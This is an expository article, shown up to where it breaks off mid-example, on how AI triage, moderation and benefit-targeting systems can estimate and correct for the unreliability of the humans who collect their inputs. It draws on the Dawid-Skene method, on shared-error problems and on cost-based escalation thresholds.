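# How AI decision systems should account for unreliable people who collect their inputs

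## How reports reach an AI system and how they go wrong

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems judge cases they cannot observe. Instead, a person called the *reporter* observes the patient, the post or the house and gives the system a *report*, which is made up of answers, notes, measurements, photographs or flags.

Hospital triage, the sorting of arriving patients by urgency, is a typical setting. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that three American emergency departments adopted between 2021 and 2023. Its inputs are age, sex, mode of arrival, vital signs, chief complaint and current medical problems. The tool computes the risk of death or intensive care, of emergency surgery and of admission, and uses these risks to recommend a level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The nurse makes the final decision. Social media platforms have a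 similar arrangement. *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023) reports that automated tools and human reviewers examine the posts that users flag, and may remove the post or ban the account.

### One case through the chain

The three reporters in these examples are invented. A junior nurse, three months into the job, is at a triage desk when a 71-year-old man walks in with a cough. A social media user flags a post that gives a local councillor's home address in a joking tone. A surveyor at the last house of a long day fills in a form about the household for a programme that uses a model to decide which families get cash support.

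The nurse's case passes through seven stages. The *event* is the man's pneumonia, which is turning into sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. He is breathing 26 times a minute and is slightly confused. At *observation*, the nurse notices the cough and hears his daughter say that he muddled his pills this morning, but she does not count his breaths. At *selection*, she dismisses the daughter's remark as family chatter. At *recording*, the form requires a breathing rate, so she enters 18, which looks about right. At *wording*, she describes the complaint as "cough, 3 days, probably the cold that's going round". The *model* computes a low risk for an elderly man with normal breathing and a cold, and the *decision* is level 4, so he sits in the waiting room.

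Five of the seven stages were over before the model was involved. The flagging user selects, records and words the report with one tap on a menu, so the report carries very little information. Crawford and Gillespie (2014) point out in *What is a flag for?* that a flag signals an objection but leaves little room for its degree or its reasons. This user taps "spam" because it comes first in the menu. The classifier finds nothing commercial in the post and leaves the address up. The surveyor has the opposite problem, a long form with dozens of places to make a mistake.

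### Kinds of fault

The most common fault is probably omission. Treloar, Ting and colleagues (2025) filmed 135 surgical ward rounds at two hospitals for *Lost in transcription* and compared what was said at the bedside with the intern's note. Of 1,230 points that clinicians had classed as major, the interns left out 28.3% and got another 4.1% wrong. One patient said she still felt nauseous, but the intern recorded that she denied nausea. Everyone knew they were being filmed, so everyday notes may well be worse.

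The nurse's reading of 18 is an example of mismeasurement. In *Accuracy and interobserver-agreement of respiratory rate measurements by healthcare professionals*, Latten, Spek and colleagues (2019) had 448 health professionals and students measure a volunteer's breathing rate in five short videos. 78% of the measurements fell within four breaths a minute of the true rate. The rest included rates as low as 6 and as high as 64.

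A reporter can also have every fact right and misjudge how serious the case is. In *Nurses’ accuracy and self-perceived ability using the Emergency Severity Index triage tool*, 69 Swiss triage nurses graded written cases, so they could not mismeasure or overlook a patient. They still gave the right level in only 59.6% of ratings. Nurses may make fewer errors in practice: a Brazilian study, *Accuracy of emergency department triage using the Emergency Severity Index*, classed 16,426 of 96,071 initial nurse scores (about 17%) as wrong. It compared them with the physician's score at the end of the visit, which drew on facts that no nurse could have had at triage, so some of those "errors" were reasonable. Such judgements do reach AI systems as inputs. A review by Souza, de Oliveira and colleagues (2026), *Artificial Intelligence in emergency department triage*, includes a South Korean system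 that starts from the triage level already assigned and predicts whether it needs revision.

*Framing* is wording, order or comment that changes how a case appears without changing its facts, such as adding "probably the cold that's going round". The best evidence of its effect in ordinary work concerns human readers. Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, examined 108,019 emergency visits by patients with heart failure who were short of breath. When the triage entry mentioned heart failure, physicians tested 8.8% of patients for a blood clot in the lung, compared with 13.4% when it did not, after adjustment for differences between the patients. Clots turned out to be about equally common in both groups, at 1.2% and 1.1%.

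Reports can also go wrong when people copy text from earlier ones. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, found that half of all the words in 104 million clinical notes duplicated earlier notes, and about half of the duplication came from a different author. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, checked the copied text in 173 intensive-care notes against orders, drug records and scans. They found at least one error in 86% of the notes, and in 10% the whole physical examination came from somebody else's note. Most of the errors were omissions, but 11% were statements that had once been true and no longer were. A system that counts agreement between notes as confirmation will also trust a mistake more once it has been copied.

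Deliberate false reporting is easiest to document on platforms. Meta (2021) removed a network of accounts in Vietnam for mass reporting, which means coordinating reports to get an account or post wrongly taken down. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Reporting for Duty*, a network based in Pakistan had urged users the previous year to mass-report critics of Islam and of the government, and some members of the Ahmadi religious minority.

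### Measuring a reporter

*Reporter reliability* is how often a reporter's reports match the truth. It is measured with two numbers because missing a sign that is present and recording one that is absent are different errors. *Sensitivity* is the share of cases with the sign in which the reporter records it as present, and *specificity* is the share of cases without the sign in which the reporter records it as absent.

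In *The accuracy and feasibility of respiratory rate measurements* (Loots, Dekker and colleagues, 2022), a researcher accompanied Dutch general practitioners (GPs) on urgent home visits, stood behind them and counted the patient's breaths for a full minute. The sign being assessed was fast breathing, defined as 22 or more breaths a minute. Some GPs counted for at least 15 seconds and others judged by eye.

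| GP's method | Fast, recorded as fast | Fast, missed | Not fast, recorded as not fast | Not fast, recorded as fast | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted | 12 | 2 | 19 | 0 | 86% | 100% |
| Estimated by eye | 9 | 12 | 26 | 1 | 43% | 96% |

The table does not prove that counting alone made the difference, because the GPs chose whom to count and the numbers are small (the 43% could plausibly be anything from 22% to 66%). But among these patients, entries of "not fast" were wrong less often when the GP had counted. Of the 38 patients whom GPs judged by eye to be breathing normally, 12 were breathing fast, compared with 2 of the 21 who got that entry after a count. A system that receives the entry without the method cannot treat the two differently.

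The same study contains both random and systematic error. Random error scatters to either side of the truth. For example, the counted rates differed from the researcher's by only 0.27 breaths on average, but individual counts were off by up to about six breaths in either direction. Counting for longer, or twice, reduces this error. Systematic error runs mostly in one direction, such as when GPs estimated the rate and missed 12 fast breathers but raised one false alarm. More estimates from the same GPs would only make the wrong answer look more certain. Fixing systematic error requires changing the method, or measuring the bias and correcting for it.

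Lack of skill and lack of honesty also need different remedies. Suppose the surveyor enters "sound roof" for a house whose roof leaks. If she misunderstood the question, training will help. If she never went up to the house and copied the answer from the one next door, training will mostly teach her to invent better answers, and the programme needs surprise revisits instead. The junior nurse is somewhere in between, because she didn't mean to deceive anyone but entered a number because the form required one. Latten and colleagues warn that systems which force staff to enter a breathing rate may get inaccurate estimates. A compulsory field can replace a visible gap with an error that is hard to detect, which seems to me worse.

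Seniority is a poor guide to either quality. The interns whom Treloar and colleagues filmed ranged from 35.5% to 88.9% accuracy on major points, and time in the job did not explain the spread. They wrote up a median of only seven rounds each, so chance will account for some of it. Reliability has to be estimated separately for each reporter. Dawid and Skene (1979) showed in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* that this is possible even when nobody knows the true answers.

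### Wrong decisions and where they come from

Sensitivity and specificity describe the reporter, while *under-triage* and *over-triage* describe errors in the decision. Under-triage gives a case less urgency than it needs, and over-triage gives it more. The coughing man at level 4 is under-triaged. Under-triage may delay treatment for the critically ill, while over-triage may divert scarce resources and worsen crowding (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*). Medicine tolerates more over-triage than under-triage. For trauma patients, the American College of Surgeons has suggested that 5% under-triage and 25% to 35% over-triage are acceptable, according to the review *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care*.

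AI tools vary widely in their rates of under-triage and over-triage. Across 10,030 emergency cases, Heerschap and colleagues found that one language-model tool had 13.1% under-triage and 29.5% over-triage, while a version with extra rules had 29.8% and 27.4%. The review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* gives ranges of 2% to 17.2% for under-triage and 8% to 29% for over-triage. Rates like these don't distinguish errors caused by the report from errors caused by the model.

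A wrong decision is an *input error* if a correct and complete report would have prevented it, and a *model error* if the system would make it even with such a report. In principle, one can tell which it is by correcting the report, running the system again, and checking whether the new decision is right.

Latten and colleagues tested how miscounted breathing rates affect four standard scoring rules for critical illness. The rules are fixed arithmetic and the true breathing rates were known, so any change in the score came from the input. Miscounts changed the points for breathing in 8.8% of cases under the least affected rule and 37.1% under the most affected, because the rules use different cut-offs. The 37.1% rule adds a point at 15 breaths and another at 30, just above two of the true rates in the videos (13 and 28), and people tended to count slightly high. The harm from a given miscount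 therefore depends on the system as well as on the reporter. A changed score may not change the decision, since breathing is only one item in each rule.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* includes an example of model error, an asthma case in which the model's explanation mentioned the warning sign but then gave reasons to dismiss it.

A report should count as complete if it includes everything an observer could have reported at the time. Otherwise, every unforeseeable deterioration would count as an input error. Input and model errors can also occur in the same case, and they may cancel out, as when a nurse understates how urgent a case is and an overcautious model raises the rating. Some input errors need to be fixed by changing the tool, such as when it never asks about confusion and nobody mentions it. Clinicians gave both tools tested by Heerschap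 and colleagues their lowest ratings on whether they asked enough questions.

### What no processing can recover

Suppose two 71-year-old men have the same cough and the same recorded breathing rate. Only one is confused, but the nurse records nothing about confusion for either. Their reports are identical, so a model will treat them the same way, even if it is bigger or reasons for longer.

Information theory has a general form of this, the data processing inequality. Let X be the patient's true state, Y the report, and Z anything the model computes from the report alone. Then

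I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I, the mutual information, measures how far knowledge of one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Processing can preserve what the report carries about the patient, or lose some of it, but cannot add to it.

A model can still estimate the probability that a patient is confused, but it will give both men the same estimate. If one in five past patients with similar reports proved to be confused, it can assign a probability of 20%. If nurses at this desk usually leave the field blank when all is well, the blank is mild evidence that the patient is not confused.

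The inequality holds only as long as the report is the model's sole link to the patient. The system can create a new link by asking the nurse whether the patient knows what day it is, or by checking another source. Whether the answer is worth the delay depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. The flagged post and the roof will usually still be there to check tomorrow, but the patient's breathing rate on arrival can't be checked even minutes later, because a second count would measure a later state.

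### What a good reporter adds

A person in the room has a wider view of an event than a microphone or a sensor. A system that skips the reporter and takes in everything raw can therefore miss things the reporter would have noticed, even though a reporter can lose information by selecting what to pass on.

Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, studied 17 family doctors in the Toronto area who used ambient scribes, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. Fourteen of them said that information was lost when nobody spoke it aloud. Patients said "it hurts here" and pointed. One doctor discussed weight loss and nutrition with a woman who had metastatic cancer, and the note left out the cancer because neither of them had mentioned what both already knew. The same doctor described feeling a lump, telling the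 patient only that it needed investigating, and writing down afterwards how worrying it was. In general, a recording captures examination findings only if the doctor says them aloud.

Reports also go wrong when the wrong details are selected. One patient mentioned heartburn in passing and the software made it the primary diagnosis. A man said that his wife's leg hurt too, and her leg pain went into his note. A competent human reporter would have left out the heartburn and attributed the leg pain to the wife. A human scribe can also stop and ask questions, whereas a passive recorder cannot recover a gesture afterwards. One doctor had used typing as a check, because a note that looked too short was a reminder of questions not yet asked.

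These are mostly interview accounts from late 2024, and the products have surely improved since. Better transcription would fix the misattributed leg, but the inequality implies that it could not recover the pointing gesture or the feel of the lump.

### Kinds of evidence

Researchers can use statistical and decision theory to work out how a system should treat reports from someone whose sensitivity and specificity are known, but not to find those numbers. In controlled experiments, they keep the case the same and vary the reporter or the report, as with the breathing videos. These experiments are the best way to isolate a cause, but their cases are tidier than real ones and participants know they are taking part. Trials of better collection methods give only some reporters a new form or new training, to test whether a fault can be fixed.

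Studies of working systems measure how often faults occur in real use but are weaker at explaining why. In the heart-failure study, for example, Ly and colleagues could not rule out that patients had described their breathlessness as heart failure to both the nurse and the physician. A natural experiment, where some outside change alters who reports or what they gain by reporting, gives better evidence of causes at full scale, though usually in one place and for one kind of report. Incident records trace a single failure from event to decision in more detail than any survey, but they cannot yield a rate, because nobody files a record when the same bad report does no harm.

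## Estimating how reliable each reporter is

The researcher who stood behind Dutch GPs and counted breaths could calculate the GPs' sensitivity and specificity by comparing their reports with those counts. Few workplaces have such an observer, but some have several people's reports on the same cases. The pattern of agreement among those reports can show how often each person is right, even if nobody learns the true answers. But this method requires conditions that everyday reporting often doesn't meet, and most triage and field cases have only one reporter.

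### Error rates without the true answers

Dawid and Skene developed their method for errors in patient records. Their data came from five anaesthetists who, working from a standard form, rated the health of 45 patients before surgery on a four-point scale. Nobody knew the correct ratings. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) reanalyses these data.

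In the model, each case has a hidden true answer, and each reporter has an *error table* that gives, for each possible true answer, the probability of each answer the reporter might give. For a yes-or-no question, the table reduces to two numbers, sensitivity and specificity. The model also assumes that reporters err independently, so among cases with the same true answer, one reporter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

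Let π(k) be the share of cases whose true answer is k, and let θ_j(k, l) be the probability that reporter j answers l when the truth is k. If y_ij is reporter j's answer on case i, then

P(reports on case i) = Σ_k π(k) × Π_j θ_j(k, y_ij)

The product runs over the reporters, and the sum runs over the possible true answers because the correct one is unknown. Multiplying this expression across all cases gives the *likelihood*, the probability of the whole set of reports under a given choice of shares and error tables. The best estimates are those that maximize the likelihood.

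Anyone who knew the error tables could infer the true answers, and anyone who knew the true answers could count up the error tables. The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm starts from a guess, often the majority vote, and alternates between the two:

1. *Expectation.* Treat the current shares and error tables as correct, and use Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each true answer in each case.
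2. *Maximization.* Treat those probabilities as correct, and recount the shares and error tables. A case with a 70% chance of a true "yes" counts as 0.7 of a "yes" case and 0.3 of a "no" case.

The steps repeat until the estimates stop changing. Dawid and Skene called this "slow but sure", but the algorithm can settle on an answer that is better than similar answers but not the best overall, so it is worth running from several starting points.

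It also needs a lot of data. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, counted 63 unknowns in the ratings: 12 error rates for each of the five anaesthetists, and three numbers for the mix of patients. Estimates of that many unknowns from 45 patients are likely to be very unstable.

Yes-or-no questions are less demanding. Walter and Irwig fitted the same kind of model to three readers' assessments of chest X-rays from 1,692 men from asbestos mines and mills. Each reader had looked for pleural thickening, a change in the lining of the lungs.

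| Reader | Sensitivity, with the majority as the truth | Sensitivity, from the model | Specificity, from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.5% | 76.5% | 98.9% |
| 2 | 75.0% | 64.4% | 96.5% |
| 3 | 84.2% | 74.9% | 99.0% |

Taking the majority as the truth makes all three readers look more accurate than they are, because when two of them miss thickening in the same man, their misses count as correct. The model's estimates are still rough. It estimated that only about 5% of the men had thickening, so the standard errors on sensitivity range from 11 to 17 percentage points, and even 1,692 X-rays were too few to show whether reader 2 really misses more than the others.

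The estimates do change how much weight a lone report should get. By these estimates, the chance that the man has thickening is 27% if only reader 1 reports it and about 6% if only reader 2 does, mainly because reader 2 raises about three times as many false alarms.

A single accuracy score for each reporter would hide such differences. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated 12 annotators of widely varying quality labelling 1,500 items, with three, five or seven votes on each. Dawid and Skene's method recovered the true labels six to seven percentage points more often than a majority vote, while a vote weighted by one score per annotator barely improved on the majority. The gain from Dawid and Skene's method grew to between 8.7 and 10.8 points when annotators missed positives more often than they raised false alarms, as the GPs did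 when they judged breathing by eye. The simulated annotators made their mistakes independently, as the method assumes, so these gains are close to a best case.

### Learning the model and the reporters together

An AI system usually has other information about a case besides the answers that it is trying to check. Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, put that information to use. They replaced the fixed share of positive cases with p_i, a classifier's own probability that case i is positive. For a yes-or-no question, the expectation step then becomes

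μ_i = a_i p_i / (a_i p_i + b_i (1 − p_i))

where a_i is the probability of the reports on case i if the sign is present, b_i is their probability if it is absent, and μ_i is the updated probability that it is present. The maximization step re-estimates each reporter's sensitivity and specificity and also retrains the classifier, with μ_i as the target. A better classifier gives better estimates of the reporters, and the other way round.

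Raykar and colleagues first tried this on 2,115 regions of mammograms with known biopsy results, using five simulated radiologists, two good and three poor. A classifier trained on the majority vote ranked a random cancer above a random benign region 88.2% of the time. Joint learning raised this to 91.3%, almost the same as training on the biopsy results (91.5%). They then used 75 breast lesions that four real radiologists had read. Joint learning improved the classifier from 82.8% to 87.9%, compared with 90.9% when it was trained on biopsy results. But the inferred answers, which matter for judging the radiologists, were hardly better than the majority vote (94.4% compared with 93.7%).

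The classifier's features in these tests came from the scan and did not depend on who read it, but a triage model gets most of its features from the nurse. Her invented breathing rate of 18 and her remark about a cold support each other, so a classifier trained on both could make her look reliable. Joint learning can check a reporter only to the extent that some inputs reach the system by another route, such as a monitor or the patient's old records.

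### A worked example with three reporters

When "yes" and "no" are equally common and each reporter is equally accurate on both, agreement rates alone give the answer and EM is unnecessary. Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, derive the formulas. Suppose that A, B and C report independently with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. For each of them, let

u = 2 × accuracy − 1

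so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1. The three values are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. For each pair, let c = 2 × agreement rate − 1. If the two err independently, c equals the product of their u values.

| Pair | Agreement | c |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 74% | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 |
| A and C | 58% | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |
| B and C | 56% | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 |

Now take somebody who knows only the agreement column. Multiplying A's two c values gives a product with u_A in it twice and u_B and u_C once each. Dividing by c_BC removes the other two:

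u_A² = c_AB × c_AC / c_BC = 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64

So u_A is 0.8 and A's accuracy is 0.9. The same step gives 0.36 for u_B² and 0.04 for u_C², so B's accuracy is 0.8 and C's is 0.6. The square roots could also be negative, since three people who were wrong as often as these are right would agree with each other just as much. Bonald and Combes rule this out by assuming that reporters are better than chance on average.

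Suppose that A says yes while B and C say no. Each report multiplies the odds of "yes" by the reporter's chance of giving that answer if the truth is yes, divided by the chance if it is no:

(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.2 / 0.8) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 9 × 0.25 × 0.667 = 1.5

Odds of 1.5 mean a 60% chance of "yes", so the system should accept the answer from A, the best reporter, even when B and C both disagree. Their reports only change how confident it should be in A's answer, from 60% when both disagree to 98% when both agree. A majority vote would be right 87.6% of the time, which is worse than relying on A alone.

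### When reporters share their errors

Let C stop observing and copy B's answer every time. B and C now agree on all cases, and A agrees with each of them on 74%. The formulas become

u_B² = 0.48 × 1 / 0.48 = 1

u_C² = 0.48 × 1 / 0.48 = 1

u_A² = 0.48 × 0.48 / 1 = 0.23

B and C, whose reports are identical, both get a rating of 100%, while A's rating drops from 90% to 74% even though A's behavior hasn't changed. The system treats a reporter rated 100% as never wrong, so whenever A disagrees with B and C, it sides with them with complete certainty. A is right in 69% of those disagreements, so the system's accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, the same as B's.

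Copying does happen, for example in hospital notes. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives similar formulas for three medical tests and concludes that the formulas "clearly have no basis" when the independence assumption fails.

Correcting the accuracies would not fix this on its own. Suppose the system rates B and C at their true 80% but still treats their answers as independent. When A says yes and the others say no, it calculates the odds of yes as 9 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.56 and answers no. The copied answer adds no information, so the odds should be 9 × 0.25 = 2.25 and the answer should be yes. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives a similar example with three AI judges, two of which share training data and prompts. Its remedy is a model with a term for each pair of judges that represents how strongly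 the two tend to agree, whatever the truth is.

People can also make the same errors without copying each other. Walter and Irwig note that clinicians with similar training are likely to misjudge the same patients in similar ways. Differences in case difficulty also make errors coincide, and Raykar and colleagues acknowledge that nearly all radiologists recognise an advanced cancer. Suppose half of all cases are easy, and three reporters each get all the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones right. Each reporter is 80% accurate overall, but each pair agrees on 76% of cases, from which the formulas give an estimated accuracy of 86%.

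One response is to estimate the difficulty of each case too. In a model called GLAD, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes, the probability that reporter m is right about case i is

1 / (1 + exp(−α_m β_i))

where α_m is the reporter's ability and β_i is how easy the case is. *CleanPatrick* (2025) applied GLAD to 496,377 votes by 933 medical crowd workers on faults in an image collection. That was an average of ten votes per case, and no triage desk has ten nurses for each patient.

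Reporters' cases also have to be similarly difficult. If a senior nurse takes the confusing patients and leaves the sprained ankles to a junior, she may make more mistakes and still be the better reporter. Assigning cases at random solves this. Where that isn't possible, it helps to compare reporters only on similar cases.

### Detecting and preventing shared errors

With three reporters, a statistician usually cannot detect shared errors from the data, since the agreement rates in the copying example fit the formulas exactly. Four or more reporters provide enough data to test the fit, but Walter and Irwig warn that such a test may have little power. Van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues also report difficulties with such tests in *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research*.

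Modelling the dependence has a similar problem. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that estimated error rates depend on the form of dependence the analyst assumes, and that analysts can rarely use the data to tell the forms apart. According to *Latent Class Analysis*, a review of tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, this is typically still very difficult with up to ten tests per patient.

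In follow-up work, Albert and Dodd found that knowing the true answer for even a small percentage of cases makes the estimates insensitive to the assumed form of dependence, according to a summary by the US National Institutes of Health. A hospital or survey programme should therefore verify a few cases before it tries a more elaborate model.

Hiding reporters' answers from one another prevents the shared errors that come from copying. Precise questions also help. "How many breaths did you count in 30 seconds?" leaves less room for a shared prejudice than "Does he look unwell?" *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) argues that when coding rules settle almost every case, the remaining errors should be mostly random slips rather than systematic bias.

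Some questions may have no single true answer, but Dawid and Skene's model assumes one, as *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) points out. Deciding whether the flagged post's joking tone makes it harassment is partly a judgement, unlike deciding whether it contains the councillor's address. If reporters disagree about the tone, the method would record a reasonable minority view as unreliability.

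### How many reports each case needs

Walter and Irwig explain the minimum by comparing how many numbers the data provide with how many must be estimated. With one reporter, the data for a yes-or-no question provide one number, the share of "yes" reports, but three must be estimated: the reporter's sensitivity, the reporter's specificity and the true share of positive cases.

| Reporters per case | Numbers in the data | Unknowns |
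|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 |

The data can determine all the unknowns only when each case has at least three reports. With fewer, the analyst has to add constraints. A common but risky one is to treat a senior colleague as always right. If a nurse and her senior are both 90% accurate and err independently on evenly split cases, they agree on 82% of them, so under this constraint the nurse appears to be only 82% accurate.

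Two reporters are enough if the cases fall into two groups with different shares of positives, as long as each reporter's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both groups. The reports then give six independent frequencies from which to estimate six unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and two shares of positives. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) forms the groups by separating cases that an AI model scores low from those it scores high. The scores need not be accurate probabilities, but the estimates become unstable if the two groups have similar shares of positives.

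Treating unreliable reports as the truth can make a system worse than leaving it alone. Hanada and Futami tested ways to correct a model's probabilities using only unreliable reports. On income data with two to four simulated annotators, the probabilities were initially off by 6.6 percentage points on average. Adjusting them to match the raw reports increased the error to 9.2 points, while adjusting them to match reports corrected for estimated error rates cut it to 0.8.

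The score-group method would be hard to justify in triage because it requires error rates to be the same across groups. Patients with high risk scores tend to be visibly ill, so nurses probably report their signs more accurately. The scores also depend on what the nurse entered, which violates the same requirement.

Another way to estimate reliability with only two reporters is to use cases whose answers are already known. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used two labellers, both language models, and started the EM algorithm from 400 cases that people had labelled.

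### When there is only one reporter

A nurse who records confusion in 10% of her patients may be catching every case, or 20% of her patients may be confused and she is missing half of them. Determining which is true requires information beyond her reports.

*Seeded cases* are cases with known answers that an organiser mixes into ordinary work. *VGGSounder* (2025), a benchmark of labelled video clips, combines them with Dawid and Skene's method. It fixed the answers for a trusted subset of clips, each with five independent annotations, and set each annotator's initial error table from their mistakes on that subset. EM then started from these tables and estimated the answers for the remaining clips.

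Seeding requires many cases. If a reporter's true sensitivity is 80%, 20 seeded cases with the sign would estimate it only to within about 18 percentage points either way, and 100 cases to within about 8. Estimating specificity requires a separate set of cases without the sign. A hospital also cannot seed real septic patients. Written cases and videos can test how well a nurse judges or measures, but they mostly don't test how she decides what to look at and what to leave out. A reporter who recognises a test may also take unusual care over it.

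*Repeat visits* test the whole reporting process. A second person observes a sample of the cases again without seeing the first report. The sample must be random, because a programme that revisits only the houses reported as having leaking roofs will find the false alarms but none of the missed leaks. The second observer should also use a better method where one exists, or the programme will blame the surveyor for the checker's mistakes. Repeat visits work for roofs, which change little between visits, but not for breathing rates, which change quickly. Surprise visits may also deter false reports, but this is separate from measuring them.

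*Later outcomes*, such as a biopsy or a diagnosis of sepsis the next day, take little extra work to collect because the hospital records them anyway. But the report influences who gets tested, which can bias the estimates of reliability. Suppose a nurse assesses 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have sepsis. She flags 60 of those 100 and 90 of the other 900. The hospital tests everyone she flagged and a random tenth of the rest. Of the patients tested, 64 have sepsis, and she had flagged 60 of them, so her sensitivity appears to be 94% instead of 60%. Her specificity appears to be 47% instead of 90%.

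The hospital can correct this distortion by counting each tested patient from the unflagged group ten times. This works only because the hospital chose those patients at random. If doctors instead test the unflagged patients who get visibly worse, nobody knows the right multiplier. Outcomes also reflect what happened after the report, including treatment and new infections, so a nurse should not lose credit for failing to report a sign that had not yet appeared.

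*Shared priors* are for newcomers. Suppose that a new nurse has met three cases with the sign and recorded it in one. A raw sensitivity of 33% would be a harsh verdict on so little evidence. Plain EM can go further, as Pullin and colleagues note, and return error rates of exactly 0 or 1, which would leave a reporter either beyond correction or beyond hope. A prior prevents this by adding imaginary earlier cases to the count:

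estimated sensitivity = (prior successes + observed successes) / (prior cases + observed cases)

The choice of prior matters a lot at first. The default that Pullin and colleagues recommend is worth about eight cases at 60% accuracy, which gives the new nurse an estimated accuracy of 53%. *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, a guide for users of the statistical programming language Stan, suggests the equivalent of five successes and one failure for a yes-or-no question, which gives her 67%. VGGSounder gave its in-house experts, who had no track record in the data, a prior worth 50 correct answers, which would give her 96%.

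After 60 cases with 20 successes, the estimates from the two weaker priors have nearly converged, at 36% and 38%. The strong prior still gives 64%, so a generous prior can hide a poor reporter for a long time. It is better to base the prior on the reporter's colleagues. Pullin and colleagues describe a hierarchical version of the model that learns from the data how good reporters are on average and how much they vary. It pulls each person's estimate towards the average, most strongly for those with the fewest cases. Platforms that score users by their past flags have the same problem with new accounts, which have no history.

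### Skill that changes over time

All of these estimates assume that a reporter's error rates stay constant. One of Dawid and Skene's anaesthetists rated every patient three times, several weeks apart, but neither their analysis nor the later one by Pullin and colleagues allowed for his or her error rates to change between ratings. Walter and Irwig mention observers whose sensitivity increases over time as one reason a model may fit badly, but say little about what to do.

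The junior nurse is presumably still improving. Suppose her sensitivity rises steadily from 60% to 90% over her first 100 cases with the sign. Her average over all of them is 75%, which is 15 points below her current level. Using only the last 20 cases gives about 87%, which is closer, but with a margin of error of about 15 points either way. The faster people change, the shorter the window should be, although a shorter window makes the estimate noisier.

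The calculation is easy. Bonald and Combes designed their method for reports that arrive one at a time, so it needs only two running totals for each pair of reporters: the number of cases both have answered, and the number of agreements minus disagreements. Multiplying both totals by 0.98 before adding each new case would give older cases less weight, so the estimate would depend mostly on the last 50 or so.

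Cases with the sign are scarce. If the nurse sees one septic patient a week, collecting 20 cases takes nearly five months, and her skill may have changed by then. Seeded cases can supply the sign on demand, so they are better than ordinary work for tracking skill on rare conditions. Reliability can also change within a day. The surveyor may be less careful at the last house of a long day than she was that morning, and a yearly average would miss this. Random revisits would show it if the programme recorded the time of each original visit and compared early houses with late ones, pooling all its surveyors to get enough cases.

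## When a doubtful report should be escalated

An estimate of a reporter's reliability is useful only if it can change what happens to the case. The main decision is whether to *escalate*, which means treating the case as more urgent or passing it to a more expert judge. For the coughing man, that would mean seeing a doctor now instead of waiting. The right choice depends on how much risk remains after the nurse's report and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

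### The cost threshold

Let p be the probability, given the report, that the case is an emergency. Let C_false be the cost of a needless escalation and C_miss the cost of missing an emergency. Escalating costs C_false if there is no emergency, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. Waiting costs C_miss if there is one, so its expected cost is p × C_miss. Escalation is cheaper when

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

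Adding p × C_false to both sides and dividing by the sum of the two costs gives

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Pauker and Kassirer brought thresholds of this kind into medicine in 1975. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* extends the idea from treatment to other decisions, including referral to a higher level of care. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derived the same formula for machine learning and pointed out that it can be right to act as if something is true when it probably isn't. For example, a bank can be right to block a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

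Elkan also warned against measuring the two costs from different baselines. His example is a published German loan dataset in which refusing a good customer costs the bank 1 and refusing a bad one costs 0, although the bank keeps the same cash either way. The equivalent mistake in triage is to forget that escalating a real emergency also takes up a doctor's time. C_miss should be the harm of the miss minus the cost of escalating that patient.

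The formula assumes that the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 2% of cases given a 2% risk turn out to be emergencies. When the probabilities are not calibrated, a threshold tuned on past cases can work better than the formula. *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010) found this for a classifier of malicious edits.

### Two nurses, one report

Suppose that 5% of the cases at a triage desk are emergencies, and that missing one does 50 times as much harm as a needless escalation. A case should then be escalated when its probability of being an emergency is above a threshold of 1/51, or about 2.0%. Suppose also, for simplicity, that every emergency has a danger sign and no other case does.

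An experienced nurse with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90 reports no danger sign. By Bayes' rule, the remaining risk is

(0.05 × 0.05) / (0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.90) = 0.29%

so the case can wait. A novice with a sensitivity of 0.60 and the same specificity makes the same report about a similar patient. She misses 40% of emergencies instead of 5%, so the risk is

(0.05 × 0.40) / (0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.90) = 2.29%

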